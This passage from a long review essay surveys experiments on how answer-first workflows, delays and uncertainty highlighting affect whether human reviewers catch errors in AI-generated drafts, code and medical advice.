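| Both choices right | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% (not significant) |

The researchers conclude that forcing benefited the high group more and might widen the gap between the two groups. The difference is visible on the full answer, but the gains were close in choosing which ingredient to remove, at 17 points for the low group and 21 for the high group. They also tested the designs separately within each group, and finding a significant effect in only one group does not establish that the groups differ. This evidence doesn't justify an organisation choosing its reviewers by personality.

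The high group gained most from the forcing designs but liked them least. Its trust ratings fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and its preference ratings from 3.75 to 3.44, while the low group's ratings did not change significantly. A manager who surveys staff after introducing such a design may hear the strongest complaints from the reviewers it helps most.

In the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants picked ingredients from menus. None of the three designs asked for a written justification or made users consider explicitly why an AI suggestion might be wrong. The researchers ran three further exploratory designs but left them out of the paper, so the 2021 results are no evidence for or against making reviewers write reasons. Later accounts sometimes misdescribe the experiment. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for example, says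 it made users consider explicitly why a suggestion might be wrong.

### Second readers and concurrent readers in radiology

Radiologists faced the same choice before language models existed, with computer-aided detection software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. In second-reader use, the radiologist first reads the scan unaided, then turns on the marks and looks again. In concurrent use, the marks are there from the start. This avoids the second look and can be quicker, but the radiologist may anchor on the marks or on their absence.

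Under a strict second-reader rule, radiologists may not drop their own finding just because the software did not mark it, so the software can only add findings. This matters because the British breast-screening readers detected far fewer of the unflagged cancers with the AI's prompts than without them. Under the strict rule, a cancer recorded on the first look would have stayed on record. However, the protection depends on a careful first look, and radiologists who know that the marks are coming might skim.

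Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven saw the AI's output along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then clicked to reveal the AI's output and could revise their diagnosis. The researchers took the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the right answer and chose mostly images on which those experts had disagreed.

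Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered first. The gap looks small because most findings were absent in most dogs, and agreement on those absences raised both figures. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists reported it in 71% of cases if they saw the flag immediately and in 65% if they answered first.

The 60% threshold for flagging findings allowed a more precise test of anchoring. A finding at 59% confidence and one at 61% should look much the same on the X-ray, but only the second gets a flag. The estimated chance of reporting a finding jumped at the threshold by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the flags from the start, and by 11 points among those who answered first. The flags may explain little of the 11-point jump, because radiologists who answered first hardly ever revised their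 answers after seeing them.

The eight radiologists who answered first made 10,560 diagnoses and changed 70, or 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. In 47 of the 70, they added a finding that the AI had flagged. In 18, they withdrew a finding that it had not flagged, which a strict second-reader rule would have forbidden. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists (94% against 90%), so they rejected a good deal of sound advice. Answering first reduced anchoring on the AI mainly because the AI then had almost no effect on their diagnoses.

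### Better discrimination or less agreement

Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance that requires a design to help people tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Fogliato and colleagues report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI output on the X-ray findings on which experts usually agree, so d′, the measure of sensitivity from the previous section, can be calculated for those findings. The meal-planning figures allow a rougher calculation.

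| | Wrong suggestions rejected | Right suggestions rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, AI shown immediately | 36% | about 28% | 0.2 |
| Meals, AI held back | 52% | about 33% | 0.5 |
| X-rays, AI shown immediately | 62% | 4% | 2.1 |
| X-rays, own answer first | 66% | 6% | 2.0 |

The meal planners rejected more output, both right and wrong, but also became somewhat better at choosing what to reject. The radiologists rejected slightly more of both, but their sensitivity did not change. The experiment gives no sign that they chose better, though it could have missed a modest improvement, because the groups had eight and eleven people and the standard errors on the wrong output were two to four points.

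Anchoring also seems to depend on the stakes. For flagged findings that needed immediate care, the two groups of radiologists differed by only two percentage points (67% and 65%), while for less critical findings they differed by eleven (76% and 65%). Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is tentative and needs testing. It suggests that experts may already form their own view when a mistake would be dangerous, and that asking them to answer first would mostly affect minor points.

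*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows that hiding the AI's answers can lower accuracy compared with showing them. Some participants saw a model's top two answers, while others answered smaller subtasks without seeing the model's answers. On a low-confidence subset of questions, seeing the two answers raised accuracy over the unaided baseline by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points, not a significant change, when it was wrong. The subtask group scored 25.1 points below the two-answer group when the model was right, and the two groups did not differ significantly when it was wrong. The paper interprets this as a sign of lower overreliance risk, but the subtask group had no detectable gain in accuracy to offset its loss. Its participants did not see the AI suggestion after answering, so the result applies only to withholding the suggestion, not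 to delaying it.

### What people learn by answering first

In the largest of these experiments, people made better decisions when they answered before seeing the advice, though perhaps not because they questioned it more. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had 1,156 online participants estimate the risk that criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss their trial, and 732 estimate the risk that borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 cases. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see advice from a statistical model trained on past cases, either in different ways or not at all.

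Each estimate's score was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who put the risk of default at 30% for a borrower who repaid would score 1 − 0.3², or 0.91.

| Average score | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Advice shown immediately | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Answer first: before seeing the advice | 0.772 | 0.799 |
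| Answer first: after seeing the advice | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Final answers were better with answer-first than with immediate advice in both settings, but the differences, though statistically significant, are tiny. In the third row, people who had not yet seen the advice for the current case did almost as well as people who had, and much better than people who never saw any. These first answers already showed between two thirds and three quarters of the total gain over no advice. Green and Chen conclude that the model had trained these people. Someone who commits to 60% and then sees the model's estimate of 30% learns something they can apply to the next case.

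There was no sign that people used the advice more when it was better. In the answer-first group, how much the model influenced a prediction was unrelated to how accurate the model was in that case. People who had seen the model perform worse even rated its accuracy higher. Scores therefore rose without people getting better at telling good advice from bad. Learning from the model works when the model is better than the person on average, as it was here, but a reviewer who learns from a faulty system will pick up its faults.

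Asking participants for their own answer first also reduced racial bias in how they adjusted the model's estimates. When participants saw the advice immediately, they deviated from the estimates towards higher risk for black defendants and lower risk for white ones, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. When they answered first, the gap was 0.6 points.

Green and Chen also tested a form already filled in with the model's estimate, which participants could change. This is similar to placing an AI draft in the reply box. Scores did not differ significantly from those when the estimate was shown beside an empty form. However, this result may not apply to written drafts, because a page of finished prose is harder to overwrite than a number on a scale.

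Fogliato and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Fogliato and two others, similar to Green and Chen's, detected neither anchoring nor a difference in performance between the workflows.

### What a delay tells people about the AI

Waiting for a suggestion gives people time to think, but it may also change what they believe about the system, and the two effects are hard to separate. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, varied the speed of an algorithm that gave advice on simple visual recognition tasks. When the algorithm was slower, people followed good algorithms more and bad algorithms somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they often used the time to think about how they and the algorithm each arrived at an estimate.

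Park and colleagues found that people got better at telling good algorithms from bad ones. A reviewer at work usually has one system, which is right most of the time, and has to find the individual drafts in which it is wrong. Judging that a tool is generally reliable might even make her less watchful for its rare failures.

The effect of a delay may come from lower trust in the AI. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) argue in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* that people judge slow predictions by algorithms to be less accurate, and rely on them less, because they think prediction should be easy for a machine. If so, a delay would reduce agreement with right and wrong suggestions alike. During the 30-second wait in the meal-planning experiment, participants saw a message that the AI was processing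 the image, so some may have concluded that it was struggling.

Conversely, Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* warns that people who take a longer response as a sign of quality may trust a slow system too much. To give reviewers time to think without either side effect, a designer could tell them that the delay is deliberate and the same for every draft. The case must also be readable during the wait so that reviewers can think about it.

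The timing of supporting text may matter less than the timing of the suggestion. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants used an AI model's advice to predict people's incomes or likelihood of reoffending, and some also received analyses written by a language model. These analyses did not significantly change accuracy, overreliance or underreliance, whether they appeared one after another or all together.

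### Answering first when the draft is long

All these experiments asked for a short answer, such as an ingredient, a percentage, or a yes or no, so answering first added one click or choice. A reviewer who had to write her own letter before seeing the AI's draft would have no use for the draft. For a long draft, answering first therefore has to mean committing to a few points that the finished text must get right.

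Before opening the AI draft, a doctor answering a message about a sick child might note how soon the child needs care, which condition would be dangerous to miss, and what the reply has to tell the parent. Her notes could be as short as "today; ketoacidosis; go to emergency". The draft then appears beside them. If it recommends fluids and rest, the conflict and the missing warning are obvious. She would read the message before the draft anyway, but writing notes also commits her to a view. Similarly, a programmer could list the inputs that should cause an error before opening AI-written code, and a lawyer could list the points a brief has to answer.

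The four faulty drafts in the patient-message simulation suggest that notes made in advance are suited to catching wrong conclusions and missing warnings, but much less to catching wrong details. A doctor who recognised the danger of a blood clot or ketoacidosis would probably have written it down. But nobody notes the spelling of a drug in advance, and a doctor who doesn't know that vaccination guidance has changed would write down the old version and find the same in the draft.

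At 30 seconds a message, a doctor with 50 messages a day would spend 25 minutes writing notes first, nearly all of it on messages whose drafts had nothing seriously wrong. The veterinary radiologists who answered first did not take longer per image (a median of 139 seconds, against 152 for those who saw the AI's answer at once), but they had to record the same diagnoses in either workflow, whereas notes on a letter are extra work. The radiologists' speed also varied so much, from about one minute per image to more than six, that a real difference could have gone undetected.

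Reviewers may also come to resent or ignore the AI. The radiologists who answered first called its output useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, although this difference was not significant. They rated the gain in speed at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, while the other group rated it at 4.2. Some said the tool did not fit into their work. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis is like recovering from an interruption. Short notes may be easier to reopen than a full diagnosis, because the reviewer has not finished anything yet.

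The radiologists' reluctance to revise also suggests that a reviewer whose first impression is wrong may change a correct draft to match her notes. A test of the design should therefore include drafts in which the AI is right about something most reviewers miss.

For drafts with several stages of reasoning, such as a medical report with findings, an assessment and a plan, the reviewer could commit to an answer one stage at a time. Letters don't always divide this way. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a workflow that broke complex tasks into steps and let people check the AI's intermediate answers. The workflow helped in some cases, such as hard tasks in which the AI's advice was misleading. Participants were more confident in their initial decisions and less confident after checking the advice, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a more critical attitude. They also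 note that people who get no feedback on their performance may come to rely more on misleading advice.

The other two designs are easier to apply to long drafts and require less work from the reviewer. Software can keep the draft closed for half a minute while it shows the patient's message, or until the doctor clicks a button to open the draft. With the button, she would write simple replies herself and open drafts only when she wanted help. The drafts she left closed would save her no time, and the ones she opened could still anchor her.

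None of the experiments described here separates the effect of committing to an answer from the effect of spending longer on the case, and none had reviewers make notes before reading a long text. A trial could test both with three groups: one that sees the draft at once, one that first sees only the source for 30 seconds, and one that spends those 30 seconds making notes. If the second and third groups catch equally many errors, the notes are unnecessary. The trial would also have to last for weeks to show whether people start typing "routine" into every box. The meal-planning sessions, which took about 15 minutes on average, and the radiologists' two sessions of 20 images were too short to show this.

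## Highlighting the passages the AI is least sure of

Notes made before opening a draft help a reviewer check its main points, but they don't cover every name, dose and date. While she reads, the software can highlight low-confidence spans, which are words, phrases or claims that an uncertainty estimate marks as more likely to be wrong than the rest of the draft. Highlights can raise the catch rate only if enough of them fall on real errors and the reviewer keeps checking the text in between.

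### Where the scores come from

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and at each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. The cheapest uncertainty scores use these probabilities. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, score a word by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

word score = 1 − exp[(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n]

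Suppose a model writes "ketoacidosis" as "keto", "acid" and "osis", with invented probabilities of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.99. The logarithms are −0.916, −0.051 and −0.010, and their average is −0.326. Since exp(−0.326) is 0.72, the word's score is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. The model had only a 40% chance of starting this word, but the remaining tokens were almost certain once it had begun, so averaging understates the uncertainty. Using only the least likely token would give a score of 0.60.

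This score measures how predictable the wording was. If a model could equally well have written "hospital", "emergency department" or "A&E", each has a low probability even though the advice is the same. A common misconception in familiar wording can have a probability close to 1. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901". The year is wrong (she won the physics prize in 1903), but a token-level method also gives the correct word "physicist" a moderate uncertainty score, because other words could easily have followed "Polish".

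Sampling methods, which run the same prompt several times and compare the answers, take 10 to 20 times as much computing as a single answer. Zhang and colleagues generate 20 extra answers, then use a language model to classify whether each one supports, contradicts or does not mention each claim in the original. A claim's uncertainty is the number of answers that contradict it divided by the number that either support or contradict it. If 12 answers support a claim, three contradict it and five leave it out, the score is 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2. With this score, different wordings of the same advice no longer count as uncertainty.

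The sampled answers can agree on a false claim. For example, a model that learned outdated vaccination guidance may repeat it in all 20 answers, which gives the claim a score of zero. Zhang and colleagues had five people check 2,000 spans for factual accuracy. The share of wrong spans rose from 5.8% in the lowest-scoring group to 87.6% in the highest-scoring group, so the scores help identify errors. But some spans on which the samples agreed were false, and 22.3% of the high-scoring spans were correct.

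Designers can also ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, but models often give high figures for wrong answers. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues asked a model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability it gave to "True". The model favoured "True" for 93.8% of claims, so the measure was almost useless for telling good claims from bad.

A trained probe is a small model that takes as input the language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe in *SPANUQ* uses activations from three layers to find spans that each make one claim and predict how often repeated samples would contradict each span. The researchers trained it on about 256,000 spans they had already scored by sampling. In use, it needs no extra samples and adds less than 3% to the time of one pass through the model. But because its training labels measure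 contradiction between samples, a falsehood that the model repeats consistently should get a low uncertainty score.

The remaining method predicts what a person will change. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, had six programmers correct each piece of AI-written code and scored every token by the share of programmers who edited it. If four of the six changed a token, its score was 67%. An office could train a similar model on its own records of edits, but people edit for taste as well as accuracy. A model trained on edits by doctors who mostly add warmth to AI drafts would highlight greetings, and it would not mark errors that doctors habitually overlook.

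| Signal | Sound text it may mark | Errors it may miss | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Words with many good alternatives | Falsehoods in predictable wording | Token probabilities from the model |
| Agreement across samples | Right claims that other samples get wrong | Falsehoods that every sample repeats | Many extra answers |
| Stated confidence | Right claims that the model rates low | Errors that the model rates high | One extra question |
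| Trained probe | As for the labels it learned from | As for the labels it learned from | Internal activations and training data |
| Predicted edits | Text that people reword for style | Errors that people usually overlook | Records of past edits |

None of these scores is a probability that a claim is true, but a designer can convert one into a rough probability by comparing it with expert judgements on past drafts. If experts found errors in 20% of the spans that scored 0.6, the software can treat 0.6 as a 20% chance of error for drafts of that kind. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with 7,059 passages from 150 AI-written texts, but used a web-searching language model instead of experts to judge whether each passage was supported. This conversion may fail when the model or the type of draft changes.

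The choice also depends on what the provider exposes. Stated confidence and repeated sampling need only text, so they work with any commercial model. Token probabilities can be used only if the provider returns them. OpenAI returned them for Codex, the code model in the 2023 experiment, and for GPT-4o mini, which Villavicencio and colleagues used. Reading internal activations normally requires a model that the organisation can run itself, which is why Mei and colleagues chose the openly available Qwen3-8B. A provider may return probabilities for one model and withhold them for the next, so a team should check that they are available before designing a screen around them.

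### How much text to highlight

Highlighting more text marks more of the errors but gives the reviewer more to check. Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off on spans that people had checked, 18.6% of which were wrong. After they removed the 20% that the probe scored as most uncertain, 10.5% of the rest were wrong.

In 1,000 such spans there would be 186 errors. The 800 unmarked spans would contain 84 of them (800 × 0.105), so the 200 marked spans would contain the other 102. The highlights would cover 55% of the errors, and about half of the marks would be correct. The same calculation for other thresholds and methods gives these shares:

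| Share of errors covered | 20% of spans marked | 40% marked | 60% marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 55% | 75% | 86% |
| Token probabilities | 35% | 58% | 75% |
| Agreement across samples, one score per answer | 31% | 53% | 72% |
| Stated confidence, one score per answer | 29% | 52% | 71% |
| Random marking | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The probe's first 200 marks cover 102 errors, and the next 200 cover only about 37 more. A designer using token probabilities has to mark twice as much text to cover roughly as many errors as the probe does with 20% marked. The third and fourth methods did poorly partly because they gave each answer a single score, so they could not pick out its worst passage. Sampling that scores each claim separately, as in the 20-answer procedure, would probably do better.

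These figures come from one mid-sized model, Qwen3-14B, mostly answering factual questions. Nearly a fifth of its claims were wrong, far more than in most drafts that reviewers see at work. If 100 letters contain 20 claims each and 2% of the claims are wrong, there are 40 errors. Software that marks 20% of the claims and still catches 55% of the errors would mark 400 claims, of which 22 are wrong. A reviewer who finds about 17 false alarms for every real error may soon ignore the highlights.

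A stricter threshold for marking passages would produce fewer false alarms. Marking a fixed share of every draft is unwise, because a sound letter gets as many marks as a bad one. If the threshold is a fixed score, some letters will have no marks, and the reviewer may take that to mean they are safe. The threshold can also depend on how much harm an error could do, so that the software marks a drug dose at a lower level of doubt than a greeting.

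### Highlighting in AI-written code

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested two types of highlights with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer had three short Python tasks and received code from Codex that contained errors. The code had no highlights in one task, highlights on the tokens the model had been least likely to generate in another, and highlights on the tokens earlier programmers had most often edited in the third. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and which highlights appeared in each. They chose thresholds so that both types marked almost the same amount of code, 205 characters for generation probability and 203 for predicted edits.

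| | No highlights | Low generation probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit of 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers finished significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with low-probability tokens highlighted. With likely edits highlighted, they also added significantly fewer characters than without highlights, but the time they saved was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The share of unit tests passed did not differ significantly among the three conditions. Highlighting likely edits therefore reduced effort, while the trend in accuracy was encouraging but unproven. The time limit makes these results harder to interpret because it cut off 70% of tasks without highlights and 44% with likely edits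 highlighted.

The two methods highlighted very different parts of the code. The generation-probability method often highlighted the start of a function, a comparison sign or a new variable name, where a programmer has several valid options. In one task, Codex's code added an unwanted zero to every result. The edit-based method highlighted only that zero, while the generation-probability method highlighted ordinary keywords such as "if" and "return". One participant called the low-probability highlights noise and ignored them.

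Programmers also responded differently to the two kinds of highlights. They edited 64.7% of the tokens highlighted as likely to be edited, compared with 46.5% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 26.1% with highlights and 23.2% without. Highlighting alone evidently had little effect when the code looked fine.

However, the researchers built the edit-based highlights from corrections that other people had made to the same code, and in one task the highlights marked exactly the two errors that needed fixing. An office reviewing a new draft would not have six corrected copies of it to work from. The experiment shows what very good highlights might achieve, but a model that has to predict edits in new text would make more mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training one on large logs of programmers' edits, which would show whether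 highlights based on predicted edits still help.

Interviews with the programmers also suggest how to display the scores. They disliked a single number for the whole program because it did not help them find the error. They preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they found distracting. Even with the accurate highlights, some were unsure whether to delete the marked code, add to it or replace the whole line.

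Highlighting has also helped in simpler tasks. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a handwriting recognition study by Lank and others, in which people often overlooked the software's mistakes. Marking the errors slowed people down and reduced the error rate. Mistakes are easy to confirm in this task because the original handwriting shows the right answer.

### Three ways to show doubt about medical answers

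Villavicencio and colleagues compared displays of uncertainty with 192 American adults, most of them graduates and none in a medical job. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of a written answer from GPT-4o mini. Four of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. Everyone saw the same answers and could open links or search the web, but the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four displays:

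- No uncertainty information.
- One uncertainty score for the whole answer, shown as a bar.
- A diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each.
- Red shading behind individual words, darker where the word score was higher. Participants could see the exact score and change the threshold for highlighting.

| | No display | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
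| Final answer agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Final answer was right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Word highlights raised agreement with the AI by 5.6 percentage points. The other two displays barely changed agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. No display improved accuracy. People who saw word highlights agreed more often whether the AI was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

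The size of the increase in overreliance is less certain, because the paper's text and its results table disagree. In the text, agreement with wrong answers rises from 51.7% without uncertainty information to 57.3% with word highlights. The table gives 47.2% and 58.3%, so the increase is either about 6 or about 11 points. For right answers, the text and table give nearly the same figures, and agreement rises by about 6 points. The text's figures fit the overall agreement rates better.

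Either version leads to a similar conclusion under signal detection theory. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.9 to 1.0 both with and without word highlights. The criterion (c) is between 0.4 and 0.5 without highlights and about 0.7 with them. People shown the highlights were therefore more reluctant to reject the AI's answers but not noticeably better at spotting wrong ones, possibly because light shading over most of an answer made it look broadly reliable. The experiment did not test this explanation.

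The step-by-step diagram reduced checking. Participants clicked a link for 31.8% of questions with the diagram, compared with 55.7% without it, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the AI's scores instead of outside evidence. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised all the key information.

The figures for link-clicking are inconsistent too. In the text, the diagram group's rate is 31.8% overall, 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. Half the questions were of each kind, so the overall rate should lie between the other two. The table gives higher figures for both of these rates, and one of its confidence intervals for link-clicking extends to 103.3%, although a percentage of questions can't exceed 100%. Clicking is lower with the diagram in every version of the figures,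 but the exact size of the drop is doubtful.

The displays also differed in how the scores were produced and presented. Word scores came from generation probabilities, while the other scores came from asking the model. One display was a heatmap and another was a diagram of arguments. A different result for word highlights could therefore be due to the scoring method, the visual format or the level of detail. The researchers left the models' overconfidence largely in place to reflect current systems, so the experiment does not show how well-calibrated highlights would perform.

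Some participants checked carefully after a warning and still answered wrongly because they lacked the background to judge what they found. A person with no medical training who sees "listeria" in red has to learn some medicine before the colour is useful, while a doctor would know more about what to look up.

The wording used to express uncertainty also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when it began with "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well.

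### Warning physicians with a traffic light

The most encouraging trial tested a warning about a whole recommendation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in using AI to two groups. According to the abstract of their preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of these contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

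One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on medical benchmarks, along with a percentage rating and a red, orange or green light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation and took the average. They compared this with ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy:

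- Red: the average rating was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
- Orange: the average was above benchmark accuracy but below 100%.
- Green: all three models gave 100%.

If benchmark accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 85% and 60% would average 80% and produce a red light. Ratings of 98%, 95% and 92% would average 95% but produce only an orange light. Green required certainty in every rating, so slight doubt usually led to at least a mild warning. The standard warning about AI errors stayed on screen even when the light was green.

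Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Graders did not know which group each physician was in, and they used much the same criteria as in the team's 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Flawed advice lowered scores by 14.0 points in that trial, so a gain of 7.6 points is large enough to matter. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the two trials used different models and participants.

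If the score averages all six cases equally, a gain of 7.6 points could mean a gain of 15.2 points on the three cases with faulty advice and none on the other three. It could also mean a larger gain on faulty advice and some loss on sound advice. In an office where most advice is right, false corrections to sound advice could then outweigh the benefit.

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the coloured rating only together, so its result supports only the combination. The figure alone might have made physicians more careful with every recommendation, or the rating might have directed them to the faulty ones. A trial with four groups (neither cue, the figure, the rating, both) could separate these effects.

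The errors may also have been easier for the lights to flag than errors in a clinic would be. Researchers had put them into the advice, so the rating models could recognise mistakes that they would not have made themselves. They might miss a mistake about something that none of the three had learned. GPT-5.1 also rated recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, so one of the three ratings was not independent of the system under review. The other two came from other companies' models.

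These ratings helped, while the whole-answer bar in the medical-questions experiment did not, possibly because physicians could work out what was wrong with a diagnosis after a warning. Two outside models may also have provided a better signal than the AI's confidence in its own answer, and the benchmark figure may have contributed. Both experiments asked people to judge answers to specific questions, so neither shows whether a physician who saw an orange light above a page-long letter would find the one wrong sentence in it.

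### Helping readers choose what to check in a long text

In a long draft, even accurate scores can leave the reviewer with too many passages to investigate. Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to read AI-written biographies and explanations, mark anything doubtful and describe their thinking as they went. Exact dates, names and numbers often made them suspicious, as did vague wording. Some doubts involved more than one sentence. One reader noticed that an object described as observed in 1054 was later described as first detected in 1968. Word-level scores could miss this conflict because each date might look likely in its own sentence.

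The readers wanted to see the most doubtful passages first and open further details only when they needed them. They also thought some doubts weren't worth resolving, particularly those that made little difference to the text. Mei and colleagues built U-Lens around these preferences. It lists doubtful passages in order of priority and lets the reader set a threshold. Selecting a passage opens a note on why it may be wrong and how to check it, for instance by searching for a date or asking the model to clarify a vague term. Apparent contradictions get their own entries, which must quote at least two conflicting pieces of the text.

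In the main experiment, 18 regular users of AI prepared texts for a teammate and could make only a limited number of checks. They tried U-Lens and a simpler screen that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. With U-Lens, they used their checks more efficiently, targeted them better and reported a lower workload. The task is unusually close to reviewing a long draft under time pressure, although the participants were aged 18 to 26 and were checking general knowledge.

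The comparison cannot show whether U-Lens is better than no highlights, since both screens displayed confidence scores. U-Lens also combines ranking, explanations and advice on how to check, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. It also does not show how reviewers would behave when most drafts are sound, because the researchers excluded nearly flawless texts. The result still supports turning scattered coloured words into a short list of things to do, provided the scores behind the list are good.

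### What happens to the unmarked text

The main danger of highlights is that a reviewer who knows the software marks doubtful passages may treat everything else as checked, when no one has checked it. The software has only found no sign of doubt in those passages, and it also finds none when a model repeats a falsehood consistently. The better the highlights usually are, the more reasonable it seems to skip the unmarked passages.

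The clearest evidence comes from the British breast-screening readers, who missed many more of the unflagged cancers when they had the AI's prompts. That study was tiny, and it tested people reading images rather than letters. But like highlights, the prompts direct attention to some places and leave others unmarked.

By a rough calculation, the programming experiment does not show the same effect, because programmers edited the unmarked code about as much as they would have without highlights. They left 87.1% of tokens unchanged where the edit-based highlights had not marked them, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when there were no highlights. But the second figure includes the tokens that most needed editing. The published averages imply that the highlights marked roughly 23% of tokens, and that programmers without highlights left about 87% of the other tokens unchanged.

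One of the programming tasks gives a weak hint of overreliance. Deleting the highlighted zero was enough to pass every test the programmers could run, but the code still failed in one unusual case. Three of nine programmers with edit-based highlights submitted this incomplete fix, as did three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of eleven with no highlights. Those with edit-based highlights submitted it after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 9.05 minutes for those with low-probability highlights and 7.53 for those with none. With so few people, the similar error rates and the faster times could both be due to chance.

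Whether highlights help overall depends on how much attention shifts:

catch rate = (share of errors marked × catch rate in marked text) + (share unmarked × catch rate in unmarked text)

Suppose reviewers catch a third of errors without highlights, as the doctors in the patient-message simulation did. Suppose also that with highlights they catch 80% of the marked errors but only 10% of the unmarked ones. If the highlights cover 55% of errors, reviewers catch 48.5% overall (0.55 × 80% + 0.45 × 10%). If the highlights cover only 35%, as those based on token probabilities did when they marked a fifth of the text, reviewers catch 34.5%, hardly more than without highlights. But if reviewers still caught a third of the unmarked errors, even these weaker highlights would raise the total to almost 50%.

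An average can also hide a change in which errors get through. Highlights can't mark a missing warning, so a reviewer who relies on them may catch more wrong dates but fewer dangerous omissions. Of the errors in the four faulty drafts in the patient-message simulation, the misspelt medicine is the most likely to be highlighted, because a typo is an unlikely string of letters. The outdated vaccination guidance could score as certain on every measure. In the other two drafts, the AI missed signs of a blood clot or ketoacidosis, and reassuring text about a minor illness may have contained no unlikely words. Notes made in advance suit these two cases better.

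To measure false assurance, an evaluator can plant some errors that the software will highlight and others, including omissions, that it will not. She then compares the catch rate for each group with that of reviewers who see the same drafts without highlights. If reviewers with highlights catch fewer of the unmarked errors, that drop is the harm the highlights do, and the overall catch rate alone would not reveal it. The mix of marked and unmarked errors should match the software's real coverage, because a test in which every planted error is highlighted would overstate the benefit of the highlights.

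### Highlighting evidence instead of doubt

When a reviewer selects a sentence in the draft, the software can also highlight the part of the patient's message or record that supports it. Some readers in the study by Mei and colleagues asked for this kind of link. The link makes a claim easier to check, whereas a low-confidence highlight only suggests that the claim needs checking.

The two displays also reveal different errors. An invented dose may have a high token probability but no matching passage in the record, so the reviewer could spot it by its missing link. Source links can help reviewers find omissions too, if the display shows which parts of the source the draft has not used. If a parent wrote that a sick child was constantly thirsty and the reply did not use that remark, the remark would remain unmarked in the parent's message, but the doctor would still have to recognise why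 thirst matters.

Evidence highlights can also create false assurance. The software might link "take two tablets a day" to a line in the record that names the right medicine at a different dose, and a reviewer who sees the link may not read the line. Showing the sentence and its source side by side, with the differing numbers visible, would make this mismatch easier to notice than a small citation mark would. Outdated vaccination guidance could likewise link correctly to an outdated document.

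## Deciding whether to show the AI's explanation

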